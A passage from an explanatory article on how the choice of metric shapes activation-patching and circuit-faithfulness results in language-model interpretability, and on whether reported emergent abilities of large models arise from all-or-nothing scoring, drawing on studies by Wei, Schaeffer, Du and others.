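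The logit difference also ignores every token except the two being compared. Researchers often want this, because a head that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't help the model choose between John and Mary, and the subtraction cancels its effect. But the subtraction would also hide the effect of a patch that lowered both names' logits equally, even if it made both names less likely than "the".

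*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where the other tokens matter. The paper studies how three language models answer multiple-choice questions, including some prompts that replace the usual labels A, B, C and D with letters such as Q, Z, R and X. In two of the models, the hidden states sometimes gave high logits to A, B, C and D first, and switched to the labels in the prompt only in later layers. Comparing only the logits of Q and Z would not have revealed this switch.

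Wiegreffe and colleagues report logits because they show when a component pushes an option down, which is hard to see in probabilities that are already close to zero. They also report probabilities because these show how the options compare with the rest of the vocabulary and allow comparisons between models whose logits are on different scales.

### When the logits move and the answer doesn't

A patch can also change the logit difference a lot without changing the answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, measured both on the indirect object task. They patched single directions (weighted combinations of neurons) in GPT-2 small's activations to make the model give the repeated name ("John") instead of the right one. Before patching, the right name led by about 3.5 logits on average. The table shows how much of that lead each patch removed and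 how often the model then gave the wrong name. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name was ahead on average.

| What the researchers patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| A direction in one MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| A direction in the residual stream, found from gradients | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| The whole residual stream at that layer | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A direction in the residual stream, found by optimization | 140.7% | 74.8% |

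The first row makes sense because removing 46.7% of a lead of 3.5 still leaves a lead of almost 1.9. More surprisingly, in the second row the average lead had changed sides, but fewer than half of the answers had. Presumably, large reversals on some prompts outweighed small remaining leads on others.

Makelov and colleagues still prefer logit difference. They argue that models often spread a job over several components, and that if changing each of three components removed half of the logit difference, changing all three would reliably change the answer. This is a good reason to use logit difference when searching for components, but showing that any one of them controls the answer requires checking whether the model's answers change.

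In the same experiment, the patch did change the logits, but it created most of the pathway that produced the change, which neither measure could have revealed. Earlier work had found that the MLP layer in the first row contributes little to this task, and patching the entire layer changed none of the answers and slightly strengthened the right one. The effective direction was the sum of two parts, one that differed between the prompts but had no connection to the output, and another that could influence the output but was normally inactive and hardly differed between prompts. Patching along this direction used the difference in the disconnected part to activate the other. When the researchers removed the disconnected part and patched only the rest, the reduction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%.

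The difference between measuring logits and measuring answers matters for steering, in which researchers change a model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Suppose steering cuts the logit difference between two possible next tokens from 4 to 1. If the model always takes the most probable token, its next token stays the same. If it samples, the chance of the less probable token rises from 2% to 27%, ignoring all other tokens. The effect of the same logit shift on the output therefore depends on how the model generates text. A longer answer also contains many later tokens that the logit difference doesn't measure.

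One remedy is to check a logit metric against behaviour before relying on it. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) did this in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, a study of anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift towards an irrelevant number. They gave four models 100 numerical questions with nine options each. Each question followed a sentence that mentioned a slot machine and included either a low or a high number. Their metric was the logit of the correct option minus the logit of the option that matched the irrelevant number. They compared changes in this metric with changes in the model's estimate, calculated as the average of the options weighted by their probabilities.

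The correlation between the two ranged from 0.18 to 0.75 across models and conditions, and was lowest for the instruction-tuned Llama model with high numbers. In that model, high numbers reduced the logit difference by 1.41 but moved the average estimate by only about 2% of its possible range, while low numbers reduced the logit difference by 0.78 and moved the estimate by about 6%. Owusu and colleagues kept the metric because it always moved in the expected direction. That is a reasonable basis for finding pathways, but it would be a weak one for estimating the strength of the bias in that model.

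### What the other metrics add

KL divergence compares the whole output with that of the clean run:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_i P_{\text{clean}}(i)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(i)}{P(i)}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and the effect of a patch is the amount by which it reduces the divergence. KL divergence is useful when there is no obvious wrong answer to subtract. It also helps with negative heads, because it counts a deviation in either direction as an error. With logit difference, a researcher who finds half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones may recover the full difference, or more, and think the explanation is complete. However, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, KL divergence is also affected by many changes that have nothing to do with the task.

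Measuring log-probability requires specifying only the correct answer, and a drop in log-probability is a good indicator of damage. But it flattens near its maximum, so it is a poor measure of components that strengthen an answer that is already likely. It also doesn't distinguish components that promote "Mary" from those that suppress its rivals, since both can raise the log-probability of "Mary".

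Accuracy is better suited to testing a hypothesis than to exploring. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which looks for components that may matter, from confirmatory patching, which tests a finished hypothesis by changing many components at once. Accuracy can fail badly in exploratory patching, as the three-component example shows. In a confirmatory test, the researcher may want to know whether the model still gets the answer right, which accuracy measures directly.

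Computing an extra metric takes very little compute compared with running the model, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using several metrics and trusting logit difference most where their results differ. The evidence supports this approach for exploration, provided that the researcher also checks the individual logits and at least one metric that covers the whole vocabulary. To claim that a component controls a model's behaviour, the researcher also needs to measure the share of answers that change.

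### Drawing and scoring a circuit

Researchers often want to use a list of effects to identify a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for a behaviour. They describe a circuit as a set of components or as a set of connections between components, called edges. Deciding what belongs in the circuit requires a cutoff for importance, which turns continuous effects into yes-or-no classifications. One such cutoff misclassified head 11.10. If the cutoff is based on standard deviations, whether a head counts as important also depends on how widely the effects of all the other heads vary.

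A popular automated method, ACDC, tests each edge and removes it if doing so changes the output by less than a set KL divergence. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried eleven cutoffs between 0.01 and 0.000001 on a copying task. Moving one step up or down from the cutoff they chose made the circuits two to three times smaller or larger. Circuit size therefore depends on the cutoff as well as the model. The results of their main test of what the circuits do were much less sensitive to the cutoff, changing by at most 5.5 percentage points.

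Once they have a circuit, researchers test its faithfulness, the degree to which it reproduces the full model's behaviour by itself. They ablate everything outside the circuit, which means overwriting those activations with values that carry no information about the task, and compare the outputs. A common score is the logit difference recovered:

$$\text{Logit difference recovered} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{circuit}}}{\Delta_{\text{full model}}} \times 100\%$$

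Kevin Wang and colleagues, who introduced the indirect object task in 2022, reported a faithfulness score of 87% for their circuit in GPT-2 small. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept that circuit fixed but varied the details of the test, and some versions gave scores well above 100%. Some such differences come from the metric and others from the intervention.

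### Differences that come from the score

The 87% is a ratio of averages, the circuit's mean logit difference divided by the full model's. Miller and colleagues also computed a percentage for each prompt and averaged those, which gave substantially higher scores. To see why, suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3.2 and 0.5. The ratio of averages is 90%, but the per-prompt percentages are 80% and 500%, which average 290%. Both calculations use the same outputs, so the discrepancy comes entirely from the metric.

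Miller and colleagues found that scores varied enormously from prompt to prompt, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. They took this variation as a sign that the circuit matches the model on average but fails on many individual sentences.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, offer a milder explanation for the most extreme scores. They measured unfaithfulness, the distance between a circuit's score and a perfect score of 1, using differences in probability instead of logits. Even when they found a separate circuit for each sentence, unfaithfulness reached about 20 on one sentence, while it was close to zero on most others. The worst scores came from sentences where the full model's own effect was almost zero, because the formula divides by that effect. Without the division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on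 those sentences. Miller and colleagues' score involves a similar division, so their outliers probably have the same cause. This doesn't explain the ordinary spread in their results, where half of the prompts still lay in a range up to 50 points wide.

Some researchers cap scores to limit the effect of outliers. Owusu and colleagues, for instance, set any faithfulness value above 1 to 1 before averaging over circuits of different sizes. This keeps the average stable, but a circuit with an effect 50% larger than the full model's then gets a perfect score.

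### Differences that come from the intervention

Miller and colleagues also varied how they intervened inside the model while keeping the formula the same. Ablating individual edges gave much higher scores than ablating whole components. Overwriting activations with values from one other prompt gave lower scores than overwriting them with an average over many prompts. Scores also fell when the researchers ablated at every token position instead of only at the positions that the circuit leaves out.

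Miller and colleagues argue that these choices partly define the task. They demonstrate this on a tiny transformer built by hand, so its algorithm is known exactly. One edge carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Overwriting this edge with its value from another input therefore changes nothing, and the edge seems unnecessary. Overwriting it with zeros removes the position information, and the model fails. Three automated methods had seemed to recover the circuit imperfectly because an earlier study judged them against the edges needed under zeros, while the methods themselves overwrote activations with values from other inputs. When all three methods worked on edges and were judged against the edges needed under their own kind of overwriting, they recovered the circuit perfectly.

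The largest discrepancy in this literature also comes from the intervention. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. In their copying task, the model sees five random words followed by a target word, then ten other words, then the first five again, and must produce the target. They drew the words from different frequency bands in the training data to see whether rare and common words use different circuits. They then isolated the edges found in every band's circuits and tested this shared core in two ways. The stricter test kept only the edges in the core, while the looser one kept every outgoing edge of any component with at least one edge in the core.

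In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy was about 12% under the strict test and 97% under the loose one, a gap of 85 percentage points. The gap was 22 points in the smallest model. Both tests measured accuracy on the same task, so the output metric cannot explain the gap. The loose test let information through along hundreds or thousands of edges that the method had not selected. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies use a similarly loose test, which suggests that many published circuits are less complete than their scores indicate.

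However, a finer description isn't always stricter. Owusu and colleagues built circuits for anchoring from edges and from whole components, and the edge circuits recovered the effect with a much smaller part of the network. On a scale where 1 is best, the basic edge method scored between 0.84 and 0.96, and the basic component method scored between 0.36 and 0.67. They selected and tested each circuit at the same level of detail, and working with edges let them keep a useful component while leaving out its unhelpful connections.

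The choice of prompts also affects which circuit researchers find. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small uses almost entirely different circuits for two groups of sentence templates that both test subject-verb agreement. They attribute this to the model rather than the method, and describe a case in which patching a circuit meant to encourage plural verbs made the model favour singular ones on another sentence. But circuits with different edges can also work on each other's prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits for rare and common words shared only some of their edges, yet the edges found for one frequency band improved accuracy on the others almost as much. Researchers have to test each circuit on the other's prompts to distinguish these cases, because comparing lists of edges is not enough.

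### When the intervention is only an estimate

Patching every component of a large model separately takes too long, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the metric. If $M$ is the output metric, $a$ a component's activation and $\delta$ the change that a patch would make to it, then

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

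The estimate is exact if the metric changes linearly with the activation, so its accuracy depends on which metric is used. In the example where three components each add 4 to a logit difference of −6, the estimated effect of restoring one component is 4 by logit difference, which is correct. By probability, the true effect is 0.117, which already makes the component look minor. The slope at the starting point is only 0.0025, so the estimated effect is 0.01, about twelve times smaller than the true one.

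In real models, the rest of the network also makes the output respond nonlinearly to internal changes. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching estimates with true patching effects on fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects, depending on the combination. One attention head in GPT-2, which earlier work had linked to the indirect object task, ranked seventh by true effect but 27th by the estimate, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 estimated heads would have missed it.

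Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how later layers respond to the patch, and correct for it with a second-order term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where the matrix $H$ describes how the slope changes. Applying the correction in five small steps cut the error for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the indirect object task from 20% to 3.5%. A single large step can overshoot, and for one Pythia model it raised the error from 22% to 47%. Their metric was the log-probability of the correct token, which flattens as the probability approaches 1, so some of the error they corrected may come from the metric rather than the later layers.

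## Did the choice of metric create the "emergent abilities" of language models?

The debate about emergent abilities is about networks of different sizes, whereas activation patching compares runs of one network. No theory specifies how fast a score should rise with size. The debate took shape in 2022, when Wei and colleagues gathered dozens of tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. Those models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM, date from 2020 to 2022 and are now outdated, but the arguments apply to any family of models.

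### The claim

Wei and colleagues write that performance on an emergent ability stays near random until models reach some critical scale, then rises well above random, and that no one could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues split this description into two properties, sharpness and unpredictability.

One example of a sharp rise comes from an arithmetic test in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks. The test consists of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, but the 13-billion-parameter model scored well above zero. LaMDA models showed the same pattern, but their scores rose at 68 billion parameters, with about five times as much training compute as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model.

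Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, illustrates the unpredictability. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given one example. Its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a different type of model at a similar size. Google then trained PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, and it beat chance without any significant change in architecture.

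Wei and colleagues thought that the scale at which an ability emerges can vary. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. Wei's later list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, includes every case found by then. Of these, 67 came from BIG-Bench and 51 were individual MMLU subjects.

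### The argument that scoring produced the jumps

Wei and colleagues had themselves raised the possibility that exact match makes gradual progress look like a jump, but they judged this at best an incomplete explanation. One of their reasons was that jumps also appear on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick an option. This reason is weak because accuracy on those tasks is also all-or-nothing, with credit given only when the model's top option is correct.

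Schaeffer and colleagues turned the suspicion into an argument with four premises:

1. As the models in a family grow, their loss per token on a task falls smoothly.
2. The metric distorts this progress, either because every token must be right or because only the top option counts.
3. The test has too few questions to distinguish a low success rate from zero.
4. The family contains few large models, so the chart has wide gaps where the rise occurs.

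If all four hold, a chart can show a sudden, surprising rise even though nothing in the models changed suddenly. The second, third and fourth are matters of arithmetic and test design, and nobody seriously disputes that they can have this effect. The first is an empirical claim about each task. Schaeffer and colleagues support it with the smooth fall in total loss, but a smooth total can hide sudden changes on some tasks. The argument therefore needs evidence from individual tasks, and the paper offers three kinds.

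### GPT-3's arithmetic, scored again

For arithmetic, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced accuracy with token edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that one would have to substitute, add or delete to turn the model's output into the right answer. If an answer has $L$ tokens and each is right with probability $p$, then

$$\text{Token edit distance} \approx L(1-p)$$

which changes in proportion to $p$, whereas accuracy changes roughly as $p^L$.

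Published accuracies on three-digit addition show how much the choice of metric can matter. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, cite 1%, 8% and 80% for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. Treating each answer as three independent digits gives the last two columns below.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Implied probability per digit | Implied wrong digits |
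|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 0.22 | 2.4 |
| 13 billion | 8% | 0.43 | 1.7 |
| 175 billion | 80% | 0.93 | 0.2 |

For each doubling of parameters, accuracy rose about 6 percentage points between the first two models and about 19 between the last two. The implied probability of getting a digit right rose 0.19 per doubling and then 0.13, so its growth slowed slightly while accuracy's growth sped up. Real errors aren't independent and some sums have four digits, so the calculation shows only that these accuracies are compatible with steady improvement on individual digits.

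Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on outputs from the four GPT-3 models then open to the public. Each prompt contained two solved examples and asked for either a two-digit multiplication or a four-digit addition. Accuracy rose sharply with model size when the answer had four or five digits, but token edit distance, computed from the same outputs, improved gradually.

They then kept accuracy as the metric and generated many more test questions. All four models did better than chance, and their accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. This result is stronger than the one from changing the metric, because a critic could object that a new metric measures something else. Here the metric stayed the same, and the smaller models still had some of the ability they supposedly lacked.

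Neither result gives much evidence about where the curve bends, because the two largest models differ widely in size. The 13-billion-parameter model, where Wei and colleagues had placed GPT-3's jump on the BIG-Bench arithmetic test, falls between them but was not available, so a smooth line through this range is an interpolation.

Berti and colleagues also object to the chart of the larger test, which has a logarithmic vertical axis. On some of its curves, accuracy rises from below 10% to nearly 100% between the last two models. They suggest that this is a significant jump, and on a linear scale it is. The extra questions showed that the smaller models' accuracy was above zero, but they did not make the rise any less steep.

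### Does token edit distance measure arithmetic?

Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. If each digit is one token, the answer 2724 needs only one edit, though it is off by 7,000. Conversely, if the right answer is 1000, then 999 is off by only 1 but needs four edits, as many as an answer with all four digits wrong.

A model can also improve its edit distance by learning what answers look like, without learning to add. When two four-digit numbers have a five-digit sum, the first digit is always 1. A model that writes five random digits gets 4.5 of them wrong on average, while one that writes a 1 followed by four random digits gets 3.6 wrong.

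The metric is still useful, because a model that gets the last digit right more and more often is probably learning part of the procedure, which accuracy on the whole answer would miss. A single total over all positions doesn't show how well the model predicts each digit, so scoring each position separately would help to distinguish the two kinds of progress. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* quotes Sanmi Koyejo, the paper's senior author, describing the approach similarly, as asking how well a model predicts the first digit, then the second, then the third.

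### Counting jumps across BIG-Bench

Schaeffer and colleagues had no access to the other model families, so they worked from published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that if an ability really appears suddenly, the jump should show up under every reasonable metric, whereas a jump produced by the scoring should show up only under certain metrics.

To find candidates automatically, they used a score from the BIG-Bench project. For models in order of size, with results $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ on some task and metric,

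$$\text{Emergence score} = \frac{\text{sign}(\arg\max_i y_i - \arg\min_i y_i)\,(\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i)}{\sqrt{\text{median}_i\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}$$

The numerator is the total range of the results, with a minus sign if the best result comes from a smaller model than the worst. The denominator is the size of a typical step from one model to the next, calculated using a median. The score is high when the range is much larger than a typical step, which happens if one step accounts for most of the range. BIG-Bench called this score "breakthroughness". *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives it with a companion score, linearity, which uses the mean instead of the median. One huge step increases the mean, and therefore the denominator, so the linearity score stays low.

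Berti and colleagues report that Schaeffer and colleagues counted a case as emergent only if its emergence score exceeded 100, and they consider this cutoff too strict. The score is the range of results divided by the typical step from one model to the next, so it depends heavily on how flat the curve is before the rise. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a range of 85 points and a typical step of 10, which gives an emergence score of only 8.5. Results of 5.0%, 5.1%, 5.2% and 15.2% give a score of 102, although the final step is 10 points instead of 70. A cutoff of 100 therefore selects curves with long, very flat starts, which small tests tend to produce, and can miss much larger jumps that follow moderate growth.

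By this measure, at most 5 of the 39 BIG-Bench metrics showed possible emergence. Since the score only suggests emergence, Schaeffer and colleagues also used Wei's hand-made list. On that list, jumps appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics. Exact match and the multiple-choice version of accuracy accounted for more than 92% of the jumps.

How much the 92% proves depends on what share of all the results that Wei examined came from those two metrics. If the share was 90%, about 90% of the jumps would fall under them even if the metric made no difference. Many of the other metrics look specialised, including several that score gender stereotypes, and a metric used on only one or two tasks has few chances to show a jump. A low emergence score also doesn't imply smooth progress, because results that never improve, or that move up and down at random, get a low score too. Schaeffer and colleagues answer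 part of this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores the same task with several metrics. Comparisons within a task are better evidence than the overall count because they hold the task and the models fixed.

They also warn that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families in BIG-Bench, some combinations will show a jump by chance. They put the number of combinations at about a million, but the product is 88,000. The warning still holds for the smaller number, and it applies most to tasks with few questions. One of the tasks that Wei and colleagues studied closely, on logical arguments, had only 32 questions.

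### LaMDA under the Brier score

Schaeffer and colleagues could make such a comparison directly for LaMDA because its outputs were public. They took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy jumped (three tasks, by Berti and colleagues' count) and scored them again with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. They could not run this test on most of the disputed cases, because 42 of the 67 BIG-Bench cases on Wei's list came from PaLM models, whose outputs were not available.

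A smoothly falling loss also doesn't always mean that a model is getting better at a task. Wei and colleagues had plotted the loss of LaMDA models on three multiple-choice tasks. At sizes where accuracy was still near chance, the loss fell steadily on the correct answers, and it fell on the wrong answers too. Larger models gave less extreme probabilities, so they were less often confidently wrong, but they were no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The two curves separated only at the scale where accuracy began to rise.

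For example, suppose a small model taking a two-option test always gives one option a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, and is right half the time. A larger model is no better at identifying the correct answer, but gives each option a probability of 0.5.

| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Average loss on the correct answer | 2.31 | 0.69 |
| Average one-term Brier score | 0.49 | 0.25 |

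Both continuous metrics improve greatly, yet neither model can do the task. Some of the smooth improvement in LaMDA's Brier scores may also have occurred without any gain in the ability to do the task. Comparing the probabilities of right and wrong answers, as Wei and colleagues did, is a better way to check whether the ability grew gradually.

### Partial credit that still jumps

Wei and colleagues had also tried metrics that award partial credit on three BIG-Bench tasks that require a written answer. These metrics included BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the words in an output with those in a reference text. The jumps remained, so the researchers concluded that exact match could not be the whole explanation.

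Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BLEU and ROUGE are sharp too. BLEU calculates the share of matching sequences for each length from one to four words and takes the geometric mean, so a zero for any length makes the whole score zero. Even a perfect three-word answer scores 0, because it contains no four-word sequence. In their simulations, ROUGE-L-Sum, a ROUGE variant, fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only from 5% to 10%. A metric that awards partial credit can therefore still produce an apparent threshold, so jumps that persist under BLEU and ROUGE are weak evidence against the scoring explanation.

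The loss curves are harder to explain by the choice of metric. On three tasks with written answers, the loss of LaMDA models improved before accuracy did, but Wei and colleagues also saw an "elbow" where the loss began to improve faster, at the same scale where accuracy jumped. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei singles out a task of converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, where the loss has a large kink. Scoring answers by exact match or BLEU cannot cause a kink in the loss. A few models from one family are weak evidence for a general conclusion, but later studies have also reported jumps in continuous metrics.

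### Jumps made on purpose

For their third kind of evidence, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps themselves. They chose image models because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported emergent abilities in them.

They first trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then defined a new metric, the share of images with an error below a cutoff $c$:

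$$\text{Reconstruction}_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n \rVert^2 < c\right]$$

where $x_n$ is an image and $\hat{x}_n$ the network's reconstruction. For some values of $c$, the score stayed near zero for the smaller networks and then rose abruptly. In two other experiments, networks classified handwritten characters or digits. Accuracy on single images rose gradually with size, but when the researchers gave credit only for getting every image in a group right, an apparent threshold appeared.

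The resulting curves look much like published examples of emergence, so a chart of that shape is poor evidence of a sudden change in a model. However, the experiments cannot show how the published examples arose. The researchers had measured smooth progress in their own networks, but nobody had measured whether progress was smooth on most of the language tasks.

### Is exact success what matters?

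Wei's main reply is that the jumps still matter, even though many curves become smooth under another metric. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. Perhaps 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and wouldn't help measure whether the model can add. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue similarly in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* that switching to a smooth metric doesn't explain the sudden rise in exact match, which is what evaluators care about. They accept the point about small tests, however, and measured success rates of around 1 in 100,000 in small models by sampling huge numbers of answers.

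Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares emergent abilities to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from near zero to near certainty over a short period. Both measures describe the athlete's progress accurately. Many real tasks have such a hurdle, particularly those that require long reasoning, where one wrong step can spoil everything after it.

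Much of the disagreement comes from treating two different claims as one. Schaeffer and colleagues deny that a jump in accuracy reveals a fundamental change in the model, while Wei and Hu's group maintain that the jump matters to users whatever its cause. Both claims can be true, because a model family can improve smoothly on every token and still go from useless to useful over a modest range of sizes.

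A model's usefulness also depends on more than how often it is exactly right. A programmer who can test code automatically may benefit from a model that succeeds one time in ten, while a bank that cannot check each sum might need 99.99% accuracy. A rise from 1% to 80% would still leave the model unusable for that bank. Schaeffer and colleagues conceded that the best metric depends on human preferences, and they knew of no study of whether people's judgements of quality have thresholds of their own. In translation, many different answers are acceptable, so a good answer need not match a single reference exactly.

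Wei also points to patterns that a distorting metric would not easily produce. On some tasks, performance gets worse over several model sizes before it rises sharply. If the probability of every correct token rises with model size, the probability of getting them all right must rise too, so exact match cannot turn this smooth improvement into a decline. (Multiple-choice accuracy can fall even as the probability of the correct option rises, if the probability on wrong options becomes concentrated in one of them.) In another example, chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning before it answers, made small models worse and large models much better. No rescaling that preserves the order of scores can remove this crossover between the average scores with and without the prompting. However, a crossover need not be sudden, since two gently sloping lines can also cross.

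### Smooth afterwards, predictable beforehand

The original claim also held that nobody could foresee the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues repeatedly describe performance under their preferred metrics as "smooth, continuous, predictable", but a smooth, continuous curve isn't necessarily predictable. After seeing the results, a researcher can turn any steadily rising curve into a straight line by choosing a suitable scale. A forecast requires choosing the metric and fitting the curve before anyone has tested the larger model.

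Schaeffer and colleagues predicted how a curve would change if they changed the metric, added questions or lengthened the answers, and their tests confirmed these predictions. But they did not use small models to forecast the score of a large one. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities were in this sense still unpredictable, because the paper doesn't explain how to tell which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when.

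Even a good forecast of the loss may give a poor forecast of accuracy. Suppose a developer predicts that the next model will have a loss of 0.05 per token, give or take 0.02, on a task with 20-token answers. Under the independence assumption, exact match could be anywhere from 25% to 55%. Wei accepted that a smooth substitute would be very valuable if it let people predict the metric they care about, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. The loss curves he and his colleagues plotted in 2022 had not helped them make such predictions. Windows on Theory adds that a forecaster may not know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until some model has solved it.

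This reply also has limits. Nobody had predicted a jump in 2022, but that doesn't mean nobody could have. Wei's point that one cannot extrapolate from a flat line is weaker if the line is flat only because the test was too small. A larger test would have given the forecaster a slope to extrapolate from.

### How far the 2023 result reaches

Schaeffer and colleagues weakened their claim between versions of their paper. In a preprint from May 2023, they wrote that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the version published at the NeurIPS conference that year, they changed this to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and allowed that others might be genuinely abrupt. In both versions, they say they are not claiming that language models cannot display emergent abilities.

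Public accounts went further. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) told readers that they need not worry about stumbling on artificial general intelligence, and quoted Schaeffer as saying that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The experiments don't support either claim, because none of them forecast an ability in a model that didn't yet exist. They covered two arithmetic tasks on four GPT-3 models, a few multiple-choice tasks on LaMDA, a survey of published scores, and image models built for the purpose.

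The experiments show that a sharp rise in accuracy or exact match is not enough to establish a sudden change in a model. They also show that when GPT-3's arithmetic ability was called "absent in smaller models", those models were giving correct answers too rarely for the test to detect. The experiments don't settle whether the loss on the task was smooth for most of the 137 cases on Wei's list, because nobody outside the companies could check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported cases but not all of them.

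## Which jumps remain under continuous metrics?

Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore only a few of the disputed results, because most of the models' outputs were private. Researchers who train their own models, or who use models with public checkpoints (copies saved during training), can apply any metric. Several groups have done so since 2024 and still find abrupt changes under probability, loss or the Brier score. These metrics also introduce distortions, so the findings need a closer look.

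### A bend at the same training loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. They tested the models on 12 datasets about every 43 billion tokens and plotted the scores against training loss instead of model size. On each dataset, the three models' results fell on nearly the same curve, so a small model and a large one with the same loss did about equally well.

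Scores on eight of the datasets improved from the start. On the other four, they were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then they climbed. These four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

A threshold in the loss implies a threshold in size. For a fixed amount of training data, the loss depends on the number of parameters $N$ roughly as

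$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$, $N_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants. If an ability appears when the loss falls below $\eta$, it appears in models with at least $N_0(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$ parameters. More data lowers the loss, so smaller models can then cross the same threshold. Du and colleagues therefore propose to define an emergent ability by loss instead of size, as one that is absent at higher losses and present at lower ones. The definition works only for models with the same tokenizer and similar training text, since losses are otherwise not comparable. Berti and colleagues also cite a case in which two models had matching losses but very different abilities, after a shift in the kind of text.

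To find out whether the accuracy metric caused the flat stretch, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval under two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option rose above chance at about the same loss as accuracy. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but a model can improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident. On a four-option test, always giving each option a probability of 0.25 yields a Brier score of 0.75. Du and colleagues treat this as chance level, and the models did not beat it until the loss fell to about 2.2.

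Du and colleagues raise the same objection to Schaeffer and colleagues' LaMDA results. They suspect that those Brier scores were averaged over the answer options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat chance on the four tasks compared.

The two alternatives can also hide progress. Near chance, the probability of the correct option is usually a sensitive measure. In a model that gives all four options equal logits, raising the correct one by 0.5 lifts its probability from 0.25 to 0.35. But suppose the logit for option A is always 5 higher than the others, and each option is correct equally often. The same gain of 0.5 then lifts the average probability of the correct option only from 0.250 to 0.255. Accuracy stays at 25%, and the Brier score stays far above 0.75, the score of an even guess. Brier scores in the flat stretch were also worse than that of an even guess, so the models probably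 did have strong preferences unrelated to the right answer, and these could have hidden some early progress. Du and colleagues did not plot the average logit gap between correct and wrong options, which would settle this.

An average can also stay flat under any metric because two trends cancel. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that performance on hard questions fell and then rose with scale, while performance on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. The opposing trends kept the overall score flat until performance on easy questions began to improve again, when the score rose sharply.

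The bend in Du and colleagues' curves probably does not come from accuracy's all-or-nothing scoring, at least on the two exam datasets. They did not try a continuous metric on GSM8K. The curves bend rather than jump, with scores climbing gradually once loss falls below 2.2.

A 2025 study by Gu and colleagues, summarised by Berti and colleagues, provides a sharper case. Gu's group mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and measured how well models learned the facts. When biographies made up less than a critical share of the mix, a model learned almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. A similar transition occurred as model size increased. Both transitions also appeared in the loss on held-out text.

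### Many training runs of the same size

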